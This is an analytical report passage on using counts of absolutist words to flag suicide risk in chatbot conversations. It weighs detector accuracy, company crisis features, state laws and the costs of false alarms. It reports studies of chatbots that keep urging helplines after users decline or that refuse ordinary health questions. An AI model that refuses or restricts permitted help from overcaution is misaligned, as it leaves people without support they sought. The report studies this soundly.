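Even participants with higher symptoms had an average index of 0.43%, less than half the 0.97% of the control forums. The comparison is approximate because Sehgal and colleagues do not print their list of absolutist words, but a difference this large probably reflects how people use ChatGPT. Most of what they type is not about themselves. First-person singular pronouns made up about 3% of the words the ChatGPT users typed, compared with 10% of the words in the text-counselling sessions in *Predicting Mental Health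 Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities*.

A threshold from the forums, such as the English cut-off of 1.21%, would therefore work badly. It would flag very few people in either group if applied to whole ChatGPT histories, but would flag every message containing an absolutist word if applied to separate 50-word messages.

At the rates for the two groups of ChatGPT users, the formula for text length gives about 102,000 words as the amount needed to tell the groups apart with 5% error each way. If each conversation contained 264 words from the user, the median participant's entire history would contain about 28,000.

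Much of the gap between the groups could also come from what they talked about. Mental-health conversations made up 5.7% of conversations for participants with higher symptoms and 3.1% for the others. Suppose that everyone, regardless of symptoms, had an index of 1.45% in those conversations (the average for depression forums) and 0.35% in all others. If the conversations were equally long, the averages would be:

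Higher symptoms: 0.057 × 1.45% + 0.943 × 0.35% = 0.41%

Lower symptoms: 0.031 × 1.45% + 0.969 × 0.35% = 0.38%

That would produce more than 40% of the observed gap even if both groups wrote about any given subject in the same way. The 0.35% is only a guess, but the example shows that a small difference in topics could have a considerable effect.

### Instructions, fiction and pasted text

The average is low, but instructions such as "Always answer in French" (25%) score very high. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember users' preferences, treats "always" as one sign that a user is setting a rule for the future. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that people often begin with an impersonal, commanding instruction and become more casual after the first reply. Their messages also get shorter, which leaves less text to score if they mention a personal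 problem later.

Programmers write many such rules. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examines their standing instructions for the coding assistant Cursor and quotes one that begins "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context". Two of those ten words are on the absolutist list. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts embedded in software, about 31% of prompts told the model not to do something, and one contained 155 rules. Neither study measured the absolutist index, and people write these prompts for programs rather than in ordinary chats. But a user who pasted a long set of rules into a conversation could easily trigger a gate.

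Fiction causes similar errors. A user might ask for help with a horror story that begins "Nobody ever came back from the valley, and nothing ever grew there." That sentence has an index of 25%, though the gloom is part of the story. Pasted text may not be the user's writing. A lawyer probably wrote "The tenant must keep the entire property clean," which also scores 25%.

Pasted text can also hide distress. "I can't do this any more, nothing helps" has an index of 12.5%. If the user adds it to the end of a pasted 2,000-word report with no absolutist words, the index for the whole message is 0.05%. An assistant could try to separate what users write from what they paste, but it would sometimes make mistakes, particularly when someone pastes their own diary or a draft of a goodbye letter.

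### Moving a detector from forums to chat

Word use can differ a lot even between similar kinds of writing. Haber compared blogs, forums and wikis within one company and found large differences in 10 of LIWC's 68 word categories. When he compared Twitter, business emails and the company's communities, 54 of the 68 differed that much. He concluded that scores from one medium should not be compared with scores from another without adjustment. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* that programs trained to detect depression on one social media platform were substantially less accurate on another.

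The difference between forums and chat may be smaller when people discuss their feelings. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants wrote about emotional topics either in a journal or to a chatbot. The first chatbot messages did not differ significantly from the journal entries in length or sentiment. The researchers chose the topics and didn't count absolutist words, but the result suggests that people don't necessarily become terse or emotionless when writing to a machine.

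Scoring only the conversations about the user's own life would be sensible, but it leaves very little text. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, the median participant had seven conversations in the 14 days before the survey. Among participants with higher symptoms, about 6.7% of conversations in that period were about mental health. At that rate, someone with seven conversations a fortnight would have roughly one about mental health every four weeks. At 264 words per conversation, it would take about eight months to collect 2,100 words, although someone in crisis might write that much in a single night.

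## How assistants detect a crisis and what a word count could add

ChatGPT and Claude rely on AI models that interpret what people write and can respond to a single worrying message. An assistant can't wait months to collect enough text to judge how someone uses "always" and "never". Adding a count of absolutist words would be worthwhile only if it found people those models miss.

### How ChatGPT and Claude look for risk

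OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to recognise suicidal risk in conversations. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't reply. Outside mental health experts review the guides, and OpenAI then trains the model to follow them and grades its replies against them. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

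Other automated systems monitor conversations in the background. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some content got past its blocks, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Systems that interpret language therefore still need a suitable cut-off, just as word counts do.

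One of two changes OpenAI announced in May 2026 is an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The alert includes nothing from the chat.

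The other change is meant for danger that becomes clear only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Suppose someone writes on Monday that their family would be happier without them, and on Thursday asks how to transfer a car to their sister. Thursday's message looks routine on its own, and neither message contains an absolutist word. A note about Monday's message would give the model a reason to ask how they are.

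Anthropic, which makes Claude, also combines the model's judgement with a separate detector. The company trains Claude to respond to distress with care and gives it more guidance in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic describes a small classifier that scans active conversations. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional in their country.

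The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, and Anthropic's published protocol also covers people who ask how to help someone else, so seeing the banner doesn't mean the system has judged the user to be suicidal. In the protocol, Anthropic promises to review the detection systems regularly but doesn't list any changes. An Anthropic help page also mentions a free safety plan, which in crisis care usually means a person's own list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to call.

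Neither company mentions absolutist words, or word counts of any kind, in these documents. Their classifiers may still respond to "never" and "nothing", because a model trained on examples learns to use whatever wording helps tell them apart. But such a model weighs those words together with the rest of the message.

### What the published scores measure

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own detection methods, so they could easily leave out people whose messages those methods miss. OpenAI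 also warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably because such conversations are rare.

OpenAI tested its October 2025 model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored the model as 91% compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use.

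Clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If they rated half of the replies as acceptable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. The 91% therefore depends partly on whose idea of a good reply the automated grader follows.

These scores also measure replies rather than detection, though a model usually has to detect the risk before it can respond well. All the test conversations were about suicide or self-harm, so the result doesn't show how often the system reacts to people who aren't at risk. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, but it doesn't publish a figure for either.

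The May 2026 results are even harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a failure rate of 40%, or a rise from 60% to 90%, which leaves a failure rate of 10%.

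Anthropic does publish rates. These are the shares of cases in which three Claude models responded appropriately, without the system prompt:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Even the oldest of the three models responded well to single messages that showed clear risk. The models did worse in longer conversations, where people reveal more as they go. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects, or about one in 1,300. This figure doesn't measure the classifier's false alarms, because the banner can appear without a refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish the classifier's accuracy. The 4.5 models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

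If a word count helps at all, it would probably be in ambiguous conversations. It would add little when someone states the danger openly. "I want to die" has an absolutist index of zero, but any of these models should recognise the danger.

Outside assessments have found problems that better detection wouldn't solve. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but the nonprofit still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support because it often misjudges when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to help. NPR found that ChatGPT didn't tell a new user about Trusted Contact, and that when she asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT at first didn't seem to have information about it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers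 a report of failures in the alerts for teenagers' accounts. An alert can fail because of the detector, the human review or the delivery of the message, and a better score would help only with the detector.

### Suicidal thoughts that nobody states

Many people only hint at suicidal thoughts. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements but inconsistently to vague or passive ones. One test message was "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The model treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. An absolutist word count would also have missed the message, because it contains none of the 19 words, but a count of death words, the stronger marker in the forum study, would have flagged it.

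Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of such hints in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* They had a language model write short first-person texts that suggested a wish to die without saying so. The instructions combined hints about death or detachment from life with situations such as unemployment or bullying. About half of the texts with such a situation were also meant to show one or two cognitive distortions. Two people read each text, and the team kept the 1,308 in which both saw suicidal ideation.

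Eight models then replied to the texts, once with a neutral instruction and once with a hint that the writer had "existential concerns". GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable for a suicidal person. To pass, a reply had to acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid making them worse and encourage the person to seek support from others, among other things.

| Model | Suitable replies without the hint | Suitable replies with the hint |
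|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models did better with the hint. Seven of the eight gave fewer replies that scored as harmful, but six gave fewer suitable replies. Perhaps the hint, which didn't mention suicide, encouraged the models to discuss the meaning of life instead of suggesting that the person talk to someone.

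All eight models are old, and the test is a poor measure of detection. A model that recognised the danger and asked "Are you thinking about suicide?" could fail because it hadn't yet referred the person to anyone, while one that ended every reply with kind words and advice to see a professional could pass without recognising the danger. The test has no texts by people who are sad, tired or philosophical but not suicidal, so it can't reveal false alarms.

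It would be especially misleading as a test of absolutist words. For all-or-nothing thinking, the instructions call for someone who feels "either perfect or a complete failure" and hints that "nothing is worth it". "Complete" and "nothing" are on the 19-word list. Half of the 20 instructions for situations and distortions contain words from the list, including "completely alone" for loneliness. The resulting texts probably contain many absolutist words, but a high index would mainly show that the model had followed its instructions and would not be evidence of how suicidal people write.

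Keeping only the texts that both readers recognised as suicidal also removed the subtlest ones, which a detector would most need help with. Because the texts did not come from real people, there is no outcome to check the readers' judgement against.

Synthetic cases are still useful for finding failures cheaply and without exposing anyone's private messages. They also let researchers change one thing at a time. For example, a tester could send an assistant "I let them down" and "I always let them down" and compare the replies. This would show whether absolutist wording affects the assistant's reply, but not whether it should affect it.

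One of Li and colleagues' results is evidence against adding a word count. The models' replies scored higher when the text contained cognitive distortions and lower when it described no particular situation. If distorted thinking already makes the danger easier to notice, a count of absolutist words would help least in the cases that models miss. This evidence is weak because the texts that described no situation also contained no distortions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

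### Where a score could enter

Any information in a count of absolutist words is already in the text, so a model given the whole text could, in principle, use those words in any way a counter could. The count can help only if the model uses the words badly or wasn't given some of the text, such as last month's conversations.

The most ambitious use of the word count would be as the sole trigger for a helpline message. To justify this, the count would have to find more people in crisis than current detectors do, with no more false alarms. That is very unlikely, because it misses "I want to die" and flags "Always answer in French".

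A company could instead add the score to the other inputs of an existing detector. The forum data give a rough idea of how much that could change. A threshold of about 1.7% flagged 54% of members of the suicidal-ideation forums and 41% of members of the depression forums, who are a better comparison than people who are well, because a detector is more likely to be unsure about someone who is distressed. Suppose the detector puts the chance of a crisis at 30%, and that the score adds information the detector hasn't already used:

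Odds if the score is high = (30 / 70) × (54 / 41) = 0.56, or a 36% chance

Odds if the score is low = (30 / 70) × (46 / 59) = 0.33, or a 25% chance

A change from 30% to 36% or 25% would rarely alter what an assistant should do. Even this overstates what a word count would add, because the detector has already processed the same words and a chat message is usually much shorter than the forum texts.

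Developers could also use the score to choose which conversations a slower, more expensive model reads in full. This is a more sensible use, because counting words takes very little computing and a false alarm would only waste some more. The score would have to help the larger model find more crises than it would in the same number of conversations chosen another way. Random selection is an easy standard to beat, but Anthropic already scans conversations with a small classifier, so the score would have to improve on that classifier's choices. It should also only add conversations for the larger model to read, because skipping those with low scores would miss people who sound calm but are in danger.

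The mildest use of the score is to prompt the assistant to ask a gentle question, such as "That sounds exhausting. How are you coping?" To test whether this helps, a company would need to randomly assign users to an assistant that uses the score to decide whom to ask or to one that asks the same number of users without it, then compare how many people in crisis say so or get help. Past conversations can't settle this, because nobody knows how people would have answered questions they weren't asked.

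### The same system with and without the score

Except for the gentle question, these uses can all be tested on past conversations by running the same system with and without the score. The comparison has to hold false alarms constant. These invented results for 1,000 people in crisis and 100,000 others show why:

| System | Crises found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Existing detector | 700 | 2,000 |
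| Existing detector plus word score | 720 | 2,600 |
| Existing detector with a lower threshold | 730 | 2,600 |

The system finds 20 more people with the score, but the company could have found 30 more, with the same number of false alarms, by lowering its existing threshold instead.

A real improvement could also be too small to detect in a small study. Suppose that, with false alarms held constant, adding the score finds 40 people the old system missed and loses 20 it had found. A simple test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

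z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6

This is above 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. With 100 people in crisis instead of 1,000, the same proportions would give 4 gained and 2 lost, and z would be only 0.8. A study would need nearly 600 people in crisis for an improvement of this size to reach significance.

OpenAI's estimates imply that it has far more than 600 such users every week. But it identified them with its own methods, so testing only on them would leave out the people its system misses, whom a new score would be meant to find. Researchers need to learn who was in crisis from a source other than the detector, such as hospital records or follow-up interviews. They could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, as Sehgal and colleagues did, and then track the volunteers' later suicidal thoughts and attempts.

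None of the studies described here has run this test for absolutist words. The closest is Du and Sun's work on forum posts, where these words added almost nothing beyond pronouns and sentiment. In ChatGPT histories, even LIWC's full set of categories reached an AUROC of only 0.591 for depressive symptoms.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This definition might cover some general assistants as well as apps sold as virtual friends. The bill excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service.

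An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. If a user expresses any of these, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define the phrase or specify a method. A company could try to defend a word count by citing the forum study, even though that study only compared groups.

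From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. It will be hard to judge accuracy from these figures, because a company that showed a helpline to everyone who typed "always" would report a very large number of referrals, and the law doesn't require it to say how many of those users were in crisis or how many people in crisis it missed.

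Nearly a dozen states now have laws of this kind, according to Hanson, and none sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Several require "evidence-based methods", while Connecticut's requires "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson knows of no highly accurate and scalable method for predicting self-harm outside clinical settings, so companies can't be sure what regulators will accept. Privacy laws in states such as Washington also restrict the use of health information that a company infers about someone. If a company stored an absolutist score as a sign of someone's mental state, those rules could well apply, even though the score is only a percentage of ordinary words.

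*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California adopted further measures to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

Another California bill, AB 1988, comes closest to ruling out a word count. California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1988* (2026) describes the version amended in April 2026, which defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged by "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". Under that definition, a count of absolutist words could not identify such an expression by itself, but it could be one input among others.

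Under the bill, the chatbot would respond to one such statement with a warning and a referral to the 988 crisis line. After a second statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

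## False alarms, missed crises and what each costs

A triage rule that flags absolutist language treats everyone it flags the same way, including the people it flags by mistake. Because crises are rare, the people flagged by mistake will far outnumber those in crisis whom it finds, so whether the rule does any good depends on how much harm false alarms and missed crises each cause.

### A million users

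At the 0.15% rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, an assistant with a million weekly users would have 1,500 in crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, a newer count, but gives no newer rate.

Suppose the absolutist index separates people in crisis from everyone else as well as it separated members of the English suicidal-ideation forums from control members (d = 0.87), and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. To leave alone 95% of people who aren't in crisis, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above their average. The share of people in crisis who score above it is:

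sensitivity = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.87) = 0.22

The gate finds about 330 of the 1,500 people in crisis and misses 1,170. It also flags 5% of the other 998,500 users, which is about 49,900 people, or 150 false alarms for every person it finds. Its positive predictive value is about 0.65%.

| Separation | Specificity | In crisis and flagged | In crisis and missed | Flagged by mistake | False alarms per person found |
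|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.87 | 95% | 330 | 1,170 | 49,900 | 150 |
| d = 0.87 | 80% | 770 | 730 | 199,700 | 260 |
| d = 0.22 | 95% | 120 | 1,380 | 49,900 | 430 |
| d = 0.22 | 80% | 400 | 1,100 | 199,700 | 500 |

The lower two rows use the difference that Sehgal and colleagues found between ChatGPT users with higher and lower depressive symptoms. They show what would happen if the words separated people less well in chat than on forums, though that difference doesn't measure crises. At 95% specificity, the gate would find about 120 people in crisis, while flagging the same share of users at random would find 75.

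The upper rows are probably optimistic, because the forum texts were much longer than most chat messages. They are slightly pessimistic in one respect, because scores on the suicidal-ideation forums were more spread out than on the control forums. Allowing for that would raise the first figure from 330 to about 440, with roughly 110 false alarms for each.

The base rate matters more than either adjustment. Even if a gate caught all 1,500 people, wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else would produce 33 false alarms per person found. To find half of the people in crisis with no more false alarms than correct ones, it could flag only 0.075% of the others. That would require a d of about 3.2, which is close to the forum-level effect size for depression. A designer who mistook that effect size for a difference between individuals would therefore expect about half of the gate's alarms to be correct.

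A service for people who are already struggling would have a higher base rate of crisis. If 1.5% of its users were in crisis, the gate in the first row would raise about 15 false alarms for each person in crisis it identified.

### Scoring every message

The table assumes that the assistant scores each user once. If it scores 20 messages separately and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that an unaffected user triggers at least one is:

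1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

About 640,000 of the million users would then be flagged by mistake, and roughly 26% of unaffected users would be flagged at least twice. California's AB 1988 would suspend a chat after two credible crisis expressions. A company that applied the same rule to word scores would wrongly suspend chats for that 26%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't. Some people habitually write "always" and will trigger the gate repeatedly, while others never will. If the same people were flagged every time, the share of people affected would stay at 5%, so the true figure is between 5% and 64%. More overlap means fewer people are affected, but those people get the same unwanted message repeatedly.

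If errors are independent, keeping the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 messages at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per message, and such a strict threshold would miss more crises.

A company can also limit how often it responds. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after a user sees it. This spares people repeated banners in one sitting but doesn't make the first one more accurate.

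### When a response is worthwhile

A large number of false alarms isn't a decisive objection by itself. People keep smoke detectors that go off for burnt toast because a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed fire.

Let p be the chance that a user is in crisis, given everything the assistant knows. Let F be the cost of responding to someone who isn't in crisis, and M the cost of failing to respond to someone who is. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not responding is p × M. Responding is better if:

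(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

M is the good this particular response would do a person in crisis, minus any harm, not the value of their life. A notice that people ignore has a small M however serious their situation is. If a response does people in crisis more harm than good, M is negative and the response isn't justified at any score.

These invented costs show how the rule works, with one unit equal to a moment's annoyance:

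| Response | F | M | Respond if the chance of a crisis is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Helpline notice | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Restricted answers | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Human review and an alert to a relative | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Police visit | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |

A user flagged by the gate with 95% specificity has a 0.65% chance of being in crisis. At that probability, the estimated harms and benefits justify only the direct question. The helpline notice would also be justified if it were twice as valuable as estimated, but the last three responses would be justified only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of 7 to 40.

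Among users the gate doesn't flag, there is one person in crisis for every 810 others. This also sets an upper limit on when a score is useful. If a response does more than 810 times as much good for a person in crisis as a false alarm does harm, the assistant should give it to everyone.

| At 95% specificity | d = 0.87 | d = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to nobody if M is below | 150 × F | 430 × F |
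| Respond only to flagged users if M is between | 150 and 810 × F | 430 and 690 × F |
| Respond to everyone if M is above | 810 × F | 690 × F |

The gate is useful only in the middle range, which narrows as the marker weakens. Nobody knows exactly how much harm false alarms and missed crises cause, but there is some evidence about each response.

### Asking about suicide

Studies have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea into people's heads, though many fear it could. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies comparing people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, either immediately or later. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 articles, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), also found no significant harm. *Research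 on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, a review, concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts.

The same seems to hold for repeated questions to children, though less certainly. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study by Hennefield and colleagues of 192 children with an average age of ten. For a year, children with a history of suicidal thoughts answered questions about such thoughts every week, and the others every month. Among children without that history, the odds of a worrying answer rose by an estimated 4% with each survey week, which was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Only 1.6% of their surveys contained such an answer, so the study can't rule out a small increase. The children with a history of suicidal thoughts showed no rise.

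In most of this research, people had agreed to take part in a study or were already talking to a clinician. An assistant that asked about suicide during a request for a cake recipe would seem strange, and perhaps alarming. The evidence suggests that the question is unlikely to cause suicidal thoughts, but not that users would welcome it.

An answer to a direct question supplies information that wording alone does not. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports that a language model built to judge people's need for support was especially likely to miss suicidal thoughts. Adding an explicit question about suicide made the model significantly more accurate. The paper points out that people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks.

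Suppose that half of the people in crisis would answer yes, along with 1% of everyone else. Among the users flagged at 95% specificity, about 165 people in crisis and 500 others would say yes, so about 25% of those who said yes would be in crisis. The score raised the chance of a crisis from 0.15% to 0.65%, and a yes would multiply it by nearly 40. A no would be less informative, because half of the people in crisis would also say no.

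### Showing a helpline

A notice that users can dismiss burdens them very little. Anthropic says on its help page that it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it, and that whether a user takes up the offer doesn't affect their account. In terms of the rule, Anthropic is assuming that M is far larger than F.

The case for accepting false alarms in order to catch more crises is weaker if people don't act on the helpline referrals they receive. Helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who contact them, according to research cited by Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, but few people contact one because a website suggested it. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly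 recommended one. One respondent went to sleep, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

The survey is small, and people who prefer helplines to chatbots were unlikely to be in it. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, so most were in a less dangerous crisis. But 60% did something constructive after the conversation: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Helping someone decide whom to contact and what to say may therefore help more than displaying a helpline number.

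*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations that researchers held with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, nearly always in its first reply. The user then declined up to ten times. On average, the most persistent chatbot kept recommending outside help after almost all ten refusals, while the least persistent nearly always stopped after the first. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help.

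Nepal and colleagues also found that a model's persistence in recommending help was separate from its concern for the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help in nearly every reply but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but urged outside help in 3% of its replies. The study can't show which approach is safer, because it involved no real people and the researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that consumer apps may add.

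If 2% of people in crisis who saw a notice called a helpline they wouldn't otherwise have called, the 330 people found by the gate would make about seven extra calls, against 49,900 unnecessary notices. Seven calls could easily justify those notices. The bigger risk is that users who have seen the notice several times while writing software instructions will ignore it when they need it. Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may start to dismiss prompts that appear too often.

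A crisis notice can also fail to appear. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an article on a mental health app's website, reports that one health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

### Restricting answers

Refusing to give someone information about suicide methods may protect them by delaying an attempt. But ChatGPT already refuses such requests because of their content, however they are worded. A gate based on absolutist words would add restrictions on other subjects, such as medicines or alcohol, for people who often write "never".

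*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) suggests what those people would lose. Researchers interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals about times when chatbots refused to discuss something. One user mentioned that a drink made him more tired than it used to, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He said the response made the conversation feel less private and the chatbot less on his side. Another user felt ashamed. One professional thought that someone who was already hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

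That last comment is about people in crisis, so what it describes lowers M as well as raising F. A refusal that drives away someone who has told nobody else may leave them worse off than a missed alarm would have.

The evidence is thin, with only 13 of the 32 users surveyed for the same study having met a refusal when seeking support. It is also not entirely one-sided. Professionals in the survey rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than users did, and respondents thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones. The users' main request, that the chatbot ask what they meant before refusing, is compatible with safety.

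An assistant that interprets the request can also restrict far fewer people. The word gate would restrict 5% of people who aren't in crisis, whatever they ask about, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests.

### Reviewers, relatives and the police

Having a person check each case before anything happens would prevent many mistakes, but the screening flags too many cases. For every million users, screening at 95% specificity flags about 50,000 each week. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 8,400 hours a week and requires 210 full-time staff. That is about 25 hours of reading for each person in crisis. A service the size of ChatGPT would need about 190,000 reviewers.

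Those reviewers would also read the private conversations of 49,900 people who weren't in crisis. Privacy is a large part of why people confide in chatbots. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% of respondents had turned to AI because they feared being judged, and 26% because they didn't want to be a burden. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young Americans. According to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds of these users had told no one.

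If such users believed that a few emphatic words could bring a stranger into the conversation, some would stop confiding. Neither survey measured how many. This would be hard to detect, because people who say less trigger fewer alarms, and the drop in alarms could look like an improvement.

Secrecy can also do harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the reason. She later died by suicide. Her parents might have learned of her suicidal thoughts from an alert, but she might also have told the chatbot nothing if it sent alerts.

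OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature reduces this conflict by letting users choose the person in advance. OpenAI says an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, but the user has accepted that risk and can withdraw at any time. Alerting a relative the user hasn't chosen is much riskier. One respondent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues was in distress about being LGBTQ+, hadn't come out, and lived in a homophobic area. A well-meant call to their family might have outed them.

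Police visits can do the most harm. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) cites a Washington Post database that lists 2,053 people with signs of mental illness whom American police fatally shot between 2015 and 2024. The article doesn't include the risk per visit, and some of those people posed a serious danger to others. But even a small risk adds up over many false alarms. If one visit in 10,000 ended in a serious injury and officers went to everyone the gate flagged, about five people would be injured each week for every million users. Nearly all of those injured would be people who had never been in crisis.

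An emergency call can still be right when someone has described a suicide attempt in progress, because a crisis is then almost certain from what they have said.

### The people who sound calm

Missed crises are harder to study than false alarms because nobody complains when a notice doesn't appear. The script used by Nepal and colleagues allows a simple test. Its 15 opening messages, which clinicians adapted from a standard suicide risk scale, range from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Only two contain any of the 19 absolutist words, one using "never" and the other "all". The absolutist index is zero for one of the most alarming messages, in which the writer claims to be at peace with the decision.

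A filter triggered by any absolutist word would have missed 13 of the 15 messages. The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations. The messages were explicit, which made them easy for a chatbot to recognise, but a crisis detector should also catch them easily.

Both methods can miss less explicit messages. Ajmani and colleagues cite a test in which someone mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. The message contained no absolutist words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, responded by listing bridges.

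Trained professionals also miss people. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a UK national inquiry which found that most people who died by suicide had been rated as low risk at their last contact with mental health services. This can happen even when the ratings are careful, because a very large low-risk group can account for most deaths even if each member's risk is small. In the example of a million users, the gate doesn't flag 1,170 of the 1,500 people in crisis, although they make up only 0.12% of the unflagged group.

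An unflagged user's risk is therefore only slightly below the average of 0.15%. An assistant that paid less attention to a worrying but calmly worded message because its score was low would do more harm than an assistant with no score.

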